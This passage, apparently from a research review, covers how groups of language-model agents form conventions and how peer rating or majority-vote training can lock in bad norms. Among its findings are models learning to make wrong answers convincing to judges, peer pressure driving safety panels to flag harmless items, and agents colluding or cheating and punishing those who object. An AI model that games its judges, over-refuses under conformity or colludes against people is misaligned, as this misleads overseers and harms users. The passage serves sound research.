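The bias matters more in larger groups. Anagnou and Salge describe a follow-up in which Flint and colleagues measured the choices of four models on eleven pairs of words, then simulated agents with the same probabilities. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) explains that querying a live model at every meeting of a large group would be too expensive. For each model and pair of words, there was a size above which every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand. Chance can lead a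 small group to either word, but it averages out in a large one, just as large groups in the G and B game rarely drift far from an even split.

A convention in a large group of language models can therefore be predictable and still arbitrary, in the sense that the winning word is no better than the others. Testing agents one at a time may not reveal which word will win.

When a group mixes models, one model's convention can spread to the rest. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports naming games with models from seven families in which the group adopted the stronger model's convention. Agents tend to repeat whatever is most common in their memory, and this tendency is stronger in larger models. No name in these games was better than another, so the stronger model's influence did not come from having a better answer.

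Agents outside the laboratory also pick up shared habits. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) studies AI agents that edited a wiki, where each had to choose a username without instructions. They built names from capitalised pieces, as in Sector61ScoutJan12. The 1,201 usernames contain 4,128 pieces, only 256 of them distinct.

A simple model reproduces this pattern. Its agents copy existing pieces at random and occasionally invent new ones. It produces 252 different pieces, and the most popular appears in 477 usernames, compared with 432 for the most popular piece on the wiki. Random copying with occasional invention is therefore enough to explain how common the pieces are, although agents may still prefer particular ones.

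Conventions also form when training changes the agents. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) trained populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 neural networks to communicate about named objects. After an average of 100,000 interactions per agent, the networks succeeded 99, 97 and 96 per cent of the time, respectively. The networks are not general-purpose language models, but the result makes it less likely that conventions depend on agents reading their history in a prompt.

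### Networks and memory

In most of the experiments above, any agent can meet any other. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) instead placed 16 agents on fixed networks where each met only three neighbours. The agents ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash and chose from ten letters, with the same rewards as in Ashery and colleagues' game. The researchers compared eight networks and memory lengths of two, five and ten meetings, running each combination 18 times (432 runs in total).

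Four of the networks were decentralised, with short paths between agents and few tight clusters. The four that Mehdizadeh and Hilbert call centralised had longer paths and often had clusters connected through a few agents. The table gives results for the shortest and longest memories. A group counts as settled once the number of letters in use no longer rises noticeably above its final level, even if the group still uses several.

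| Network | Memory | Meetings until the group settled | Matches in the last 50 meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 2 | 419 | 99.6% |
| Decentralised | 10 | 615 | 85.2% |
| Centralised | 2 | 926 | 94.2% |
| Centralised | 10 | 190 | 89.1% |

Longer memory slowed settling in decentralised networks, probably because agents kept responding to letters that their neighbours had already dropped. In centralised networks, longer memory made settling almost five times as fast, but the groups stayed divided. An agent inside a cluster keeps meeting the same few partners, so with a long memory it soon has a consistent record of the local letter and sticks to it. Agents in another cluster do the same with a different letter. An agent with a short memory changes again after a few conflicting meetings.

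The division can last because no agent gains by switching letters. An agent with two neighbours in its own cluster and one in another averages (100 + 100 − 50)/3 = 50 points per meeting if it keeps its cluster's letter, but (100 − 50 − 50)/3 = 0 if it switches to the outsider's. In Ellison's models, a risk-dominant convention can spread across such boundaries, but here no letter is risk-dominant. In all eight networks, agents that connected different parts of the network matched their partners less often than other agents did.

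Agents can therefore match each other at a high rate even while the population remains split between conventions. If agents mainly rate others in their own small group, they might all receive good ratings while the groups follow incompatible standards.

#### What rule do the agents follow?

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also compared how well two rules explain the agents' choices. In fictitious play, an agent uses how often recent partners chose each letter to estimate how likely its next partner is to choose it, then picks the letter with the highest expected payoff. In their version of reinforcement learning, an agent prefers the letter that has earned it the most on average.

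Suppose an agent remembers only its last two rounds, and in both it played Q while its partner played M. Fictitious play predicts that it will switch to M. Reinforcement learning also predicts a switch, but not to M in particular, because it gives Q a value of −50 and all nine untried letters a value of 0.

Fictitious play fitted the agents' choices better at every memory length, especially the shortest. This suggests that the agents responded more to their partners' choices than to their own rewards. The instructions may have encouraged this, because the researchers told each agent to use its history to decide which letter was most likely to succeed.

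The pattern may extend to other models. When the researchers showed 240 of the same histories to Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, they made the same choice as Gemini about 95 and 94 per cent of the time, respectively. Whole groups running on these models might still behave differently, since small differences can build up over many meetings.

Fictitious play closely resembles Young's adaptive play, so best-response learning seems a reasonable approximation for these agents. In games with unequal payoffs, it tends to favour the risk-dominant convention, even when another would be better for everyone.

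### Do groups find the better outcome?

Every name in the naming game is equally good, so the game can't show whether groups find good conventions. Other experiments use games where some outcomes leave the whole group better off.

#### Giving to strangers

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) uses a donor game with 12 agents, each starting with 10 units of a resource. In each round, half the agents decide how much to give to a partner, who receives twice that amount, so a gift of 5 units leaves the pair 5 units richer overall. The same two agents never meet again, so giving benefits the donor only if later donors reward it. They can do so because they see how a recipient behaved in the past.

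After 12 rounds, the richest six agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and write their own, and the game starts again. This continues for ten generations. Selection could easily favour selfishness, since an agent that gives nothing ends up with more unless others refuse to give to it.

The results differed across the three models. Groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative and developed increasingly elaborate ways to withhold gifts from selfish agents. Some agents also considered how a recipient's earlier partners had treated others. Groups running on GPT-4o became less trusting and more averse to risk, and ended with the lowest average scores. Groups running on Gemini 1.5 Flash came in between and changed little over the generations. When agents could also spend resources to punish others, only the Claude groups did better.

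Whether a group found the better outcome also varied between runs of the same model, depending on the strategies the first agents happened to write. All three models are now old, so their ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

#### Sharing a fishery

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, had agents fish from a shared lake. If the agents took too much, the stock would collapse, and if they took too little, some of them would starve. The researchers didn't tell them how their choices affected the stock. Agents could see how others were doing, pay to punish one another, and vote each round on a fishing rule written in ordinary language.

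The right catch limit depends on how fast the fish reproduce. In the study's model, fish stocks grow fastest when the lake is half full. If a lake holds at most 100 fish, a stock of 50 adds 5 fish per round at the lower growth rate (0.2) and 15 at the higher one (0.6). A limit suited to the lower rate would leave two thirds of the sustainable catch uncaught at the higher rate.

Gupta and colleagues gave agents either altruistic starting beliefs, such as preserving the lake for future generations, or selfish ones, such as catching as much as possible while fish were plentiful. Each run lasted 50 rounds unless the fish stock collapsed or an agent starved first.

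In the lake where the fish stock grew slowly, altruistic beliefs helped groups running on Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o last longer, while groups running on smaller models soon overfished whatever their starting beliefs. In the lake where the stock grew quickly, altruistic norms could be harmful. The smaller models often did better there with selfish beliefs, because altruistic groups sometimes caught so little that an agent starved.

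DeepSeek-R1 adjusted its rules and often lasted all 50 rounds in the lake where fish stocks grew quickly. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o typically lasted about 30 rounds, and GPT-4o hardly changed its fishing targets.

Gupta and colleagues also tested groups that lacked a shared rule, information about how others were doing, or both. Groups with neither lasted about 16 rounds on average, those with only information about others lasted about 18, and those with only a shared rule lasted 27. Among groups with selfish beliefs, those with only a shared rule lasted 38 rounds and sometimes outlasted groups that had both. The researchers suggest that agents who can see one another's results may copy whoever is doing best in the short term, which in a fishery can mean whoever is overfishing.

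#### Hunting a stag

Stag hunts are the closest test of the G and B game. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) uses a version with four players. If all four hunt the stag, each gets 10 points. A player who hunts a hare always gets 3, and one who hunts the stag gets nothing if anyone else hunts a hare. Hunting the stag therefore earns more on average only if the chance that all three others will do so is above 30 per cent. If they choose independently and with the same probability, each must be at least 67 per cent likely to hunt the stag. If each is equally likely to choose either, hunting the stag earns an average of 10/8 = 1.25 points, so the hare is the safer choice.

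In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), groups playing a four-player stag hunt never reached the better equilibrium without communication. When each agent could first broadcast a single word, cooperation rose to 96.7 per cent. GPT-4o and o1-preview also went from no cooperation to perfect coordination. The nonbinding word gave agents a reason to expect that the others would hunt the stag.

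Earlier experience could make agents more pessimistic. Lessons from other games, most of which had selfishness as the equilibrium, reduced their performance by 27.4 per cent.

In El Mir and colleagues' main test without hostile agents, a group of four different models hunted the stag together in 77 per cent of rounds. Individual agents chose the stag 89 per cent of the time, but a round failed if even one agent did not. The researchers then limited which messages each agent could see, and told only some groups about the limits.

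| Messages each agent could see | Successful rounds when told | Successful rounds when not told |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 70% | 100% |
| Two neighbours' | 5% | 100% |
| Only a central agent's, except for the central agent, who saw all | 0% | 80% |

El Mir and colleagues think that agents told about hidden messages start to worry about players they can't hear. That is plausible, but other differences in the wording of the instructions may have caused some of the effect. Agents in the "told" groups also had to consider what unseen players might have said and whether cooperation was safe. In the other groups, the researchers removed the number of players from the instructions and hid the past actions of unseen players.

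Newer models did very well in an easier version. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in pairs, with 4 points each for a successful stag hunt and 2 for a hare. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, averaged the full 4 points. GPT-5-mini averaged 3.64 and the small model Llama-3.1-8b averaged 3.56. This version was easier because the second agent in each pair could see the first agent's choice, and the researchers told both to help the group reach the best equilibrium. These payoffs also give a tipping share of only one half, so the stag is no riskier than the hare.

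Coordination is much harder in larger groups when success requires everyone to cooperate. In the ten-agent stag hunt in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), a successful stag hunt is worth 20 to each agent and a hare is worth 12. Hunting the stag is therefore the better choice only if an agent thinks each of the others is at least about 94 per cent likely to do the same.

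#### When communication helps and when it doesn't

Messages can also help agents recover from mistakes. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, had pairs of agents running on the small model Gemma-3-12B play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The program reversed an agent's choice a tenth of the time. In one game without messages, two agents with no hidden motives began retaliating out of step. By round 20 both were defecting, and they continued until the end. Across games, agents with no hidden motives returned to cooperation after mutual defection 9 per cent of the time without messages and 22 per cent of the time with them.

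Communication made some cooperative groups worse off. In another game, four agents chose between harvesting apples and cleaning, which kept the apple supply going but earned the cleaner nothing. Messages reduced the group's total reward per round from 9.38 to 8.38 in groups with one especially benevolent agent and three ordinary ones, and from 9.19 to 8.67 in groups with three benevolent agents and one ordinary one. Like the altruistic fishing groups, these agents coordinated on too much restraint, so too many of them cleaned and apples went unpicked.

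### Unfair and harmful conventions

These experiments provide good evidence that groups of language models form arbitrary conventions and some evidence that they get stuck with inefficient ones. They provide much less evidence about unjust or harmful conventions. In the naming games and stag hunts, whichever convention the agents share, each agent earns as much as the others, so no convention can favour one group over another. Ashery and colleagues suggest studying norms about gender and race next.

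None of the games includes people outside the group whose interests conflict with the group's. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that cooperation between AI agents isn't always desirable, since agents could collude against people. The stag hunt results give some reason to take this seriously, because messages that help agents trust one another could also help sellers keep prices high.

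## When does feedback from simulated peers allow a bad norm to stabilise?

Training on agents' ratings changes a model's weights, so a norm that forms among the raters can outlast the simulation. A bad norm can stabilise mainly when an answer's rating depends on what the other agents already do. If it doesn't, training has no competing conventions to settle on, though the result can still be bad if the judge makes mistakes.

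### Fixed judges

A fixed judge scores an answer the same no matter how many other agents give similar answers. The model in training does best by giving the answer the judge scores highest, whatever the other agents do, so its behaviour is not a convention. Training is then ordinary optimisation, and bad results come from a judge that rewards the wrong thing.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained small Qwen3 models on school maths problems. The models judged their own answers without seeing the solutions and learned to prefer the ones they had accepted. They had to answer without working through the problems, which kept their accuracy low. After training, the judge accepted 94 per cent of one model's answers, up from 72 per cent, but only about 20 per cent were correct, as before. A frozen copy of the original judge also accepted more of the wrong answers (89 per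 cent, up from 65), so the mistakes themselves had become more convincing.

The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true accuracy can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong. When the model could reason first and got about 84 per cent right, the gap was only 9 points. Zhou also found that the judge accepted 1.2 per cent of wrong answers, down from 71.9 per cent, when it had to commit to its own answer before using the model's.

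### Ratings that reward agreement

Peers may also rate an answer more highly because it matches what they do themselves. The following model is only an illustration. Suppose that

rating = *w* × quality + (1 − *w*) × share of peers who agree

where *w* is between 0 and 1. Agents again choose between admitting doubt (G) and always sounding certain (B), and G's quality is higher by *D*. If a share *p* of the peers follow G, then G earns the higher rating when

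*w* × *D* + (1 − *w*) × (2*p* − 1) > 0

When everyone follows B, *p* is 0. If a single agent switches to G, it gains *wD* for quality and loses 1 − *w* for disagreeing. B is therefore stable whenever *w* is below 1/(1 + *D*). If *D* is 0.5, B is stable when less than two thirds of the rating depends on quality.

Setting the two ratings equal gives the tipping share for G, which is ½ − *wD*/[2(1 − *w*)]. With *D* at 0.5:

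| Weight on quality (*w*) | Share that must follow G before the rest do best to follow |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 44% |
| 0.4 | 33% |
| 0.6 | 12.5% |
| Above 0.67 | None; B is not stable |

At a weight of 0.4, a group ends up with B if fewer than a third of its members start with G.

G's tipping share is below one half whenever the rating gives any weight to quality, so G is both risk-dominant and payoff-dominant. In the earlier payoff table, B was risk-dominant because a B-player got 3 from any partner. Here, a B-player loses the agreement part of its rating when its partners play G.

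Rare random errors therefore favour G in the long run, but a large group may never switch to it. At a weight of 0.4 and a 5 per cent error rate, a group of ten takes about 1,000 rounds on average to leave B, because four agents must err at once. A group of 100 needs 34 simultaneous errors, so in practice it will stay with B.

Raters in this model score quality as they see it, so putting more weight on quality helps only if they can recognise it. If they all mistake confidence for competence and score B 0.5 higher than G, the results are reversed. At a weight of 0.4, the group ends up with B unless more than two thirds start with G, and random errors favour B. Raising the weight to 0.7 makes things worse, because the group then moves to B from any starting point.

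### Training on agreement alone

Some methods set the weight on quality to zero. In majority-vote training, for example, a model answers the same question many times and earns a reward for each answer that matches the most common one, so the "peers" are the model's own other answers.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, this reward drives the model towards whichever answer was most likely at the start, and uses the result to explain why such training can collapse. A model that begins by answering 12 in 40 per cent of attempts, 15 in 35 per cent and 18 in 25 per cent will end up almost always answering 12, even if the right answer is 15.

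In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained several models using majority votes as the reward. Only those with extra mathematical pre-training improved. Qwen2.5-3B got better at science questions for a while, then collapsed after 500 training steps as it converged on a single output that maximised agreement. A Llama model that had failed was able to learn from majority votes once the researchers had trained it on worked reasoning, and it learned more if they had also given it extra mathematical pre-training. So agreement can be a useful reward for a model that already reasons well.

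In other experiments, majority-vote training has achieved most of the improvement that comes from training on correct answers, even though a vote gives the model no new information about the question being voted on. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) point out in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that all the questions in a training batch change the same weights, so votes on the other questions also affect the model's answer to each one. In most of their measurements, a question's own contribution made up well under 1 per cent of the change in the model's answer to it. A wrong majority on one question therefore does little damage unless many wrong majorities push the weights in the same direction.

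Errors do more damage when they point in the same direction, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose each of 100 questions pushes the model one unit towards better reasoning, and 25 of them also add an error of one unit. Errors in unrelated directions add up to about √25 = 5 units, against 100 units of useful change, while errors in the same direction add up to 25. With 10,000 questions and the same error rate, unrelated errors fall to about 0.5 per cent of the useful change, but shared errors stay at 25 per cent.

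Wilson and colleagues examined five models on maths problems and found that the errors from majority votes had little or nothing in common. In one model's first training batch, the majority was wrong on 76 questions, but the update still made correct answers more likely on 82 per cent of them. Randomly reversing up to 30 per cent of the correct labels also left the direction of training intact, but reversing the same share by one rule for all questions, based on answer length, changed it.

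This is more reassuring about arithmetic mistakes than about norms. A norm such as always sounding certain applies to every question, so ratings that favour it would push the weights the same way each time. Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to fail on shared errors, such as widely held misconceptions.

### Do model raters share the same biases?

They share a good many. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would be equally informative:

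9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The panel was right 72 per cent of the time. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. The best single judge did as well as the panel. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about 9 per cent of the time.

Copies of one model are even more alike. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between votes in juries drawn from the Qwen3 family. At a correlation of 0.95, nine judges are equivalent to about 1.05 independent votes. Mixing model families did not by itself make the errors independent.

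Training can also teach a model to exploit mistakes that judges share. Zhou showed the convincing wrong answers to judges from two other families not used in the training, and these judges also accepted more of the answers than before. Even when judges from all three families had to accept an answer for it to pass, 55 per cent of the wrong answers passed.

Models may also share preferences that people don't. Anagnou and Salge discuss an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which language models chose between human-written and model-written product descriptions, paper abstracts and film summaries. The language models preferred the model-written versions more often than human raters did. In the rating model, a shared preference like this changes the sign of *D* for every rater at once.

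### How strongly do models conform?

Raters may give weight to agreement even if their instructions mention only quality. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured this tendency in nine models with 100 pairs of opposing opinions, from immigration policy to cats and dogs. In their simulations, one randomly chosen agent at a time saw a list of everyone else's opinions and stated its own. For almost all models and pairs, the probability of choosing the first opinion fitted the formula

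½ × {1 + tanh[β × (*m* + *h*)]}

Here *m* is the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, *h* is the model's own leaning, and β is the strength of the response. The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1.

A majority against the model's own leaning can last only if β is above 1 and the leaning, *h*, is weak enough. When β is 2, *h* must be below about 0.27. An agent with a leaning of 0.2 that faces unanimous opposition states its preferred opinion 4 per cent of the time, and the opposing majority lasts. With a leaning of 0.3, it states that opinion 6 per cent of the time, and the majority eventually switches to that opinion. Two models that conform almost equally when tested individually can therefore differ in whether an opposing majority lasts in a group.

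In the rating model, *wD*/(1 − *w*) corresponds to *h*. If *D* is 0.5 and β is 2, B lasts only when *w*, the weight on quality, is below about 0.35. This is lower than the earlier limit of two thirds, which assumed that agents always choose the higher-rated norm, because a bad norm is harder to sustain when agents often go against the majority.

De Marzo and colleagues found that more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs for Gemma 3 27B fell in the range where a group can get stuck with the opinion its members lean against, compared with about 60 per cent for a small Gemini model and 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini. When they started groups with 95 per cent of agents holding the disfavoured opinion, the formula correctly separated the pairs where that majority lasted from those where it collapsed.

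De Marzo and colleagues call these outcomes misaligned, meaning that they go against the model's own leaning, which isn't necessarily the better view. The prompt also gave agents only the list of opinions to go on, which probably made them conform more than they would with an actual answer to assess.

Agents also conform more when they expect to be evaluated. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) had six models vote on questions with no right answer, such as whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. Five of the six followed their peers more often when the prompt said that the vote would affect a later evaluation. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to having its name attached to its vote, but reacted strongly to being evaluated. Raters whose ratings are scored by other agents are in much the same position.

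Conformity may also favour some norms over others. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026), six openly available models labelled content as safe or unsafe, then judged it again after reading messages from six simulated peers. The average model wrongly flagged 56.5 per cent of harmless items when the peers abstained, and 87.5 per cent when the peers all called the item unsafe. In the second case, a majority vote of the six models flagged every harmless item, including a question about the best way to gut a fish, which all six models had called safe when judging alone.

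The models went along with peers who pushed towards "unsafe" 75 per cent of the time, but with peers who pushed towards "safe" only 17 per cent of the time. A group of such raters that could see one another's labels would drift into excessive caution much more easily than out of it. Among newer models, GPT-4.1 mini went along with the peers on 8 to 20 per cent of harmless items, depending on the dataset, and GPT-5.4 mini on 12 to 58 per cent. The peers in this experiment were lines of text with fixed opinions, so Hu and Qu did not observe a norm forming. Their results do suggest having raters judge separately as a precaution.

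### Where does a group of copies start?

In the rating model, the starting share matters, and copies of one model are unlikely to start from an even split. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), copies of thirteen models played one-shot games without communicating, knowing only that the other players ran on the same model. A score of 0 meant matching the worst symmetric equilibrium, and 1 meant matching the best joint result.

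Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of seven types of two-player game. Even the small Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 12B scored between 0.7 and 0.9 in stag hunts and in games about contributing to a shared benefit. The two copies of a model could apparently find the better outcome because they reasoned the same way. This similarity hurt them in games where they had to choose different actions, and several of the smaller models scored below −0.5 in those games.

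Coordination was much worse in games with four to six agents divided into two teams. In the team version of the coordination game, the best score was 0.13 with two actions and below zero with three. Sinishaw and colleagues did not test the two strongest models in teams because of the cost.

Shared reasoning can give a pair of copies a head start on a good convention. But if the model initially favours B, most copies will start with B, and the share using G may never get near the level needed to tip the group towards G.

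### Which training methods are exposed?

Stable Alignment is closer to training with a fixed judge, because the raters' weights never changed and they were told to rate quality, not agreement. The main danger is therefore a bias that the raters already share. This danger is greater in MATRIX, because one model plays every character and the critic. If either method were repeated with the newly trained model as the rater, the judge would no longer be fixed.

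*Sotopia-RL* uses an outside judge, so agents can learn to please the judge without doing well, but they can't change its standard.

Majority-vote training is the most vulnerable to a bad norm stabilising, because it rewards only agreement. The panel of three vision-language models in *Improving Large Vision and Language Models* carries an intermediate risk. All three models train on the highest- and lowest-rated answers, and the retrained models grade the next round's answers. Nothing in the instructions rewards agreement, but a preference the models share can strengthen from round to round.

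The panel method nevertheless raised the average score on fifteen benchmarks from 48 to 57 per cent. *J-Zero* (2026) describes another system in which the judge changes along with the model it trains, and the judge's accuracy on a standard test rose from 92.6 to 94.0 per cent. So judges that change during training don't necessarily get worse. These tests mostly measure whether a model can identify a correct or better answer, so they might miss a shared habit such as unwarranted confidence.

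### Testing for a norm

Anagnou and Salge's three tests are whether behaviour becomes more uniform, whether this depends on rewards and penalties, and whether separate runs end differently. Researchers can apply these tests to training with one change. For the second test, they would repeat the training without letting the agents affect one another's rewards. Turning off the ratings after training is not enough, because the behaviour may already be in the weights.

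In the third test, a fixed judge with a strong bias should produce much the same result in every run, but peers that reward agreement may produce different results from run to run. In the rating model with a weight of 0.4, ten agents that choose their first norm by coin toss settle on B in about 17 per cent of runs. A researcher would need 16 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing B at least once.

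With 100 agents, only about one run in 2,300 would end in B, though B is just as stable once established. A safety test should therefore also start some runs with most agents following B, because a real model may have already learned B in training.

Repeated runs can also show what kind of remedy is needed. The trading firms' race for speed passes the first two tests but fails the third, because no firm can punish another for being fast. Only a new market rule, such as processing orders in frequent batches, would stop it.

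The pricing algorithms studied by Calvano and colleagues could punish one another for undercutting. Suppose a seller earns 5 per round while prices stay high, 8 in the round when it undercuts its rivals, and 2 in each of the three rounds of price war that follow. Undercutting earns 14 over the four rounds, compared with 20 for keeping the price high. The same threat can support many prices, which helps explain why the algorithms settled on different prices across runs.

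Feedback from simulated peers could go wrong in two ways. If agents compete for the top rating, they may all drift towards longer or more confident answers in every run, and only a change to the reward would stop them. If agents mark down anyone who departs from the group's habits, different runs may settle on different habits.

#### Who decides what is at stake?

Anagnou and Salge object that most experiments on norms among language models set the payoffs in advance. The naming-game prompt, for instance, states the points for matching and tells each agent to maximise its total. The results then follow largely from those payoffs and are weak evidence of what models would reward or punish on their own. By contrast, a purchasing agent told to "get a good deal" might also try to help the supplier's agent, without being given a score for either goal.

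This objection matters less for training on an explicit reward, because the designers choose what to reward. It matters more when they ask raters to apply "shared social values", as in Stable Alignment. The raters must then decide what those values require, and their answer comes from their earlier training.

None of the studies discussed here ran a full language-model training pipeline many times to see whether the resulting models had different values. Zhou repeated the main experiment three times with similar results, but that experiment tested a judge's blind spot rather than competing norms. Perhaps the closest evidence of a bad norm comes from a study by Horiguchi and colleagues, described by Anagnou and Salge, in which agents' written strategies evolved while their weights stayed the same. When the researchers prompted agents to be very bold and vengeful, in two of ten runs nearly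 all of them cheated, and they punished anyone who punished cheating.

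## How can payoffs, networks and committed minorities steer learning toward a better norm?

If a group of agents has settled on B, a designer can try to move it to G by changing the agents' payoffs, how they respond to risk, what they see of one another, or who belongs to the group. Most of these methods either lower the tipping share for G, which is 60 per cent in the G and B game, or raise the share of agents playing G above it.

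### Paying agents to switch

A bonus affects the tipping share only if it depends on the agent's own choice. For example, an agent could earn a matching bonus when it and its partner both play G. If the bonus is *x*, two G-players get 5 + *x* each, and the tipping share falls from 3/5 to 3/(5 + *x*). When *x* is above 1, the tipping share is below one half, which makes G risk-dominant.

Another option is a flat bonus for playing G, whatever the partner does. If the bonus is *y*, a G-player gets 5 + *y* with another G-player and *y* with a B-player. The tipping share is then (3 − *y*)/5, so G is risk-dominant when *y* is above 0.5.

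| Size of bonus | Tipping share with a matching bonus | Tipping share with a flat bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 40% |
| 2 | 43% | 20% |
| 4 | 33% | None; B is not stable |

A matching bonus gives nothing to an agent that plays G alone, so all-B remains an equilibrium no matter how large the bonus is. A flat bonus above 3 makes G the better choice against any partner, so all-B is no longer an equilibrium.

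Either kind of bonus needs a judge that can recognise G. If G is admitting doubt, for example, a program that rewards every expression of doubt will teach agents to hedge answers they have no reason to doubt.

#### A temporary push or a permanent change?

A small permanent bonus may do nothing for a large group that already follows B. With a flat bonus of 1, a group of 100 moves away from B only when about 40 agents err at once. At a 5 per cent error rate, that takes about 2 × 10²⁵ rounds on average.

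A flat bonus above 3 points works much faster, because every agent switches at its first chance. The designer can withdraw the bonus once more than 60 per cent of the group plays G, and the rest will follow. Withdrawing it at 50 per cent would send the group back to B. The designer can also reduce the bonus as G spreads. When a share *p* of the group plays G, any flat bonus above 3 − 5*p* is enough, which means more than 2 points at 20 per cent and more than 1 point at 40 per cent.

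Once the bonus is gone, B is risk-dominant again. A group of 100 where anyone may meet anyone will in practice stay at G, but a small group, or one whose agents meet only their neighbours, can soon return to B. Such groups need a large temporary bonus to reach G and a small permanent one to stay there.

#### Do people respond to such changes?

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, tested changes in payoffs on 1,020 students in 54 groups, most of them with 20 members. In each round, participants met a random partner and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, and every group settled on it. Green then became more profitable for a growing number of participants, and eventually for all of them. Partners who chose different colours paid a penalty, which grew with the number of people choosing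 the other colour, so the first people to switch paid the most.

In their model, the tipping share is

½ − ½ × *b*/*k*

where *b* is what a person gains by choosing the colour they now prefer and *k* is the largest possible penalty. If *b* is 14 per cent of *k*, the tipping share is 43 per cent. If *b* is 40 per cent of *k*, it is 30 per cent.

Somebody still has to go first. Andreoni and colleagues assume that people are more willing to do so if they think it will bring the change forward. Someone who expects to bring it forward by γ rounds switches once the share of others who have switched reaches

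½ − ½ × (1 + γ) × *b*/*k*

If γ is 2 and *b*/*k* is 0.4, the result is −10 per cent, so this person will switch before anyone else. If *b*/*k* falls to 0.14, the result rises to 29 per cent and the same person waits. In the simulations, groups nearly always changed if the tipping share was below 35 per cent and rarely did if it was much higher.

| What the researchers changed | Tipping share | Groups that switched to green |
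|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger gain from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Participants set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| A poll of which colour people preferred | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Information on what most people preferred at each stage | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller groups | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Faster feedback on others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |
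| A reward for four early adopters of the winning colour | 43% | 3 of 6 |

The model correctly predicted the result in 23 of the 24 groups in the first four rows. With only six groups per row, a difference such as three groups against one could easily be due to chance, but the effect of lowering the tipping share to 30 per cent is clear.

When participants could set the penalty, they set it too high and raised it over time. In *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, the same economists explain that people who still preferred blue chose high penalties first. People who preferred green then did the same to avoid the losses of a messy transition. Something similar might happen among AI agents that decide how harshly to mark one another down, so a designer may do better to cap the penalty.

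The poll worked without changing anyone's payoffs. Participants already knew how quickly preferences would change, but the poll gave them a reason to expect others to act. The one-word messages that helped language models hunt the stag probably worked in a similar way.

Faster feedback discouraged people from switching, because they quickly saw how few others had switched. Rewarding early adopters produced leaders in every group, but only half the groups followed them. Such a reward doesn't motivate people who are slightly less willing to go first, and a group needs them to switch too.

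#### Changing in two steps

Sometimes the social penalty for switching to a better norm is too large for people to switch in one step, but they can do it in stages. La Ferrara (2025) gives exact conditions for an intermediate norm to act as a stepping stone. Suppose people value the old norm at 0, the intermediate norm at 2 and the best norm at 4. Moving directly from the old norm to the best one carries a social penalty of 5, so nobody does it. If each half-step carries a penalty of 1.5, everyone gains a net 0.5 by moving to the intermediate norm and another 0.5 by moving on to the best one.

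The condition can fail at the second step. If moving from the intermediate norm to the best one carried a penalty of 2.5, people would stay at the intermediate norm. La Ferrara applies the idea to changes in female genital cutting in Somalia, where stopping halfway could leave a less severe but still harmful practice in place.

For agents that always sound certain, an intermediate norm might be to admit doubt only on the hardest questions. This would help only if the agents rated it much less harshly than admitting doubt everywhere.

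### Making agents less cautious

B's advantage in the G and B game is that it always yields 3, while G yields 5 or 0. An agent that likes risk will find G more attractive. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang, 2026) works out when such a preference changes the convention a group selects.

Their agents do not compare average payoffs. They judge each choice by its entropic risk measure, which is

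*R* = (1/β) × ln E[exp(β × payoff)]

Here E is the average over the partners an agent might meet, ln is the natural logarithm, and β is the agent's attitude to risk. A positive β gives extra weight to high payoffs, which makes the agent risk-seeking, while a negative β gives extra weight to low payoffs, which makes it risk-averse. As β approaches zero, *R* approaches the average payoff. For small β, *R* is roughly the average plus β/2 times the variance, a measure of how widely the payoffs spread.

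B always has a value of 3 because its payoff never varies. The tipping share for G becomes

(exp(3β) − 1) / (exp(5β) − 1)

| Attitude to risk (β) | Value of G if half the others play it | Tipping share for G |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (risk-averse) | 1.2 | 85% |
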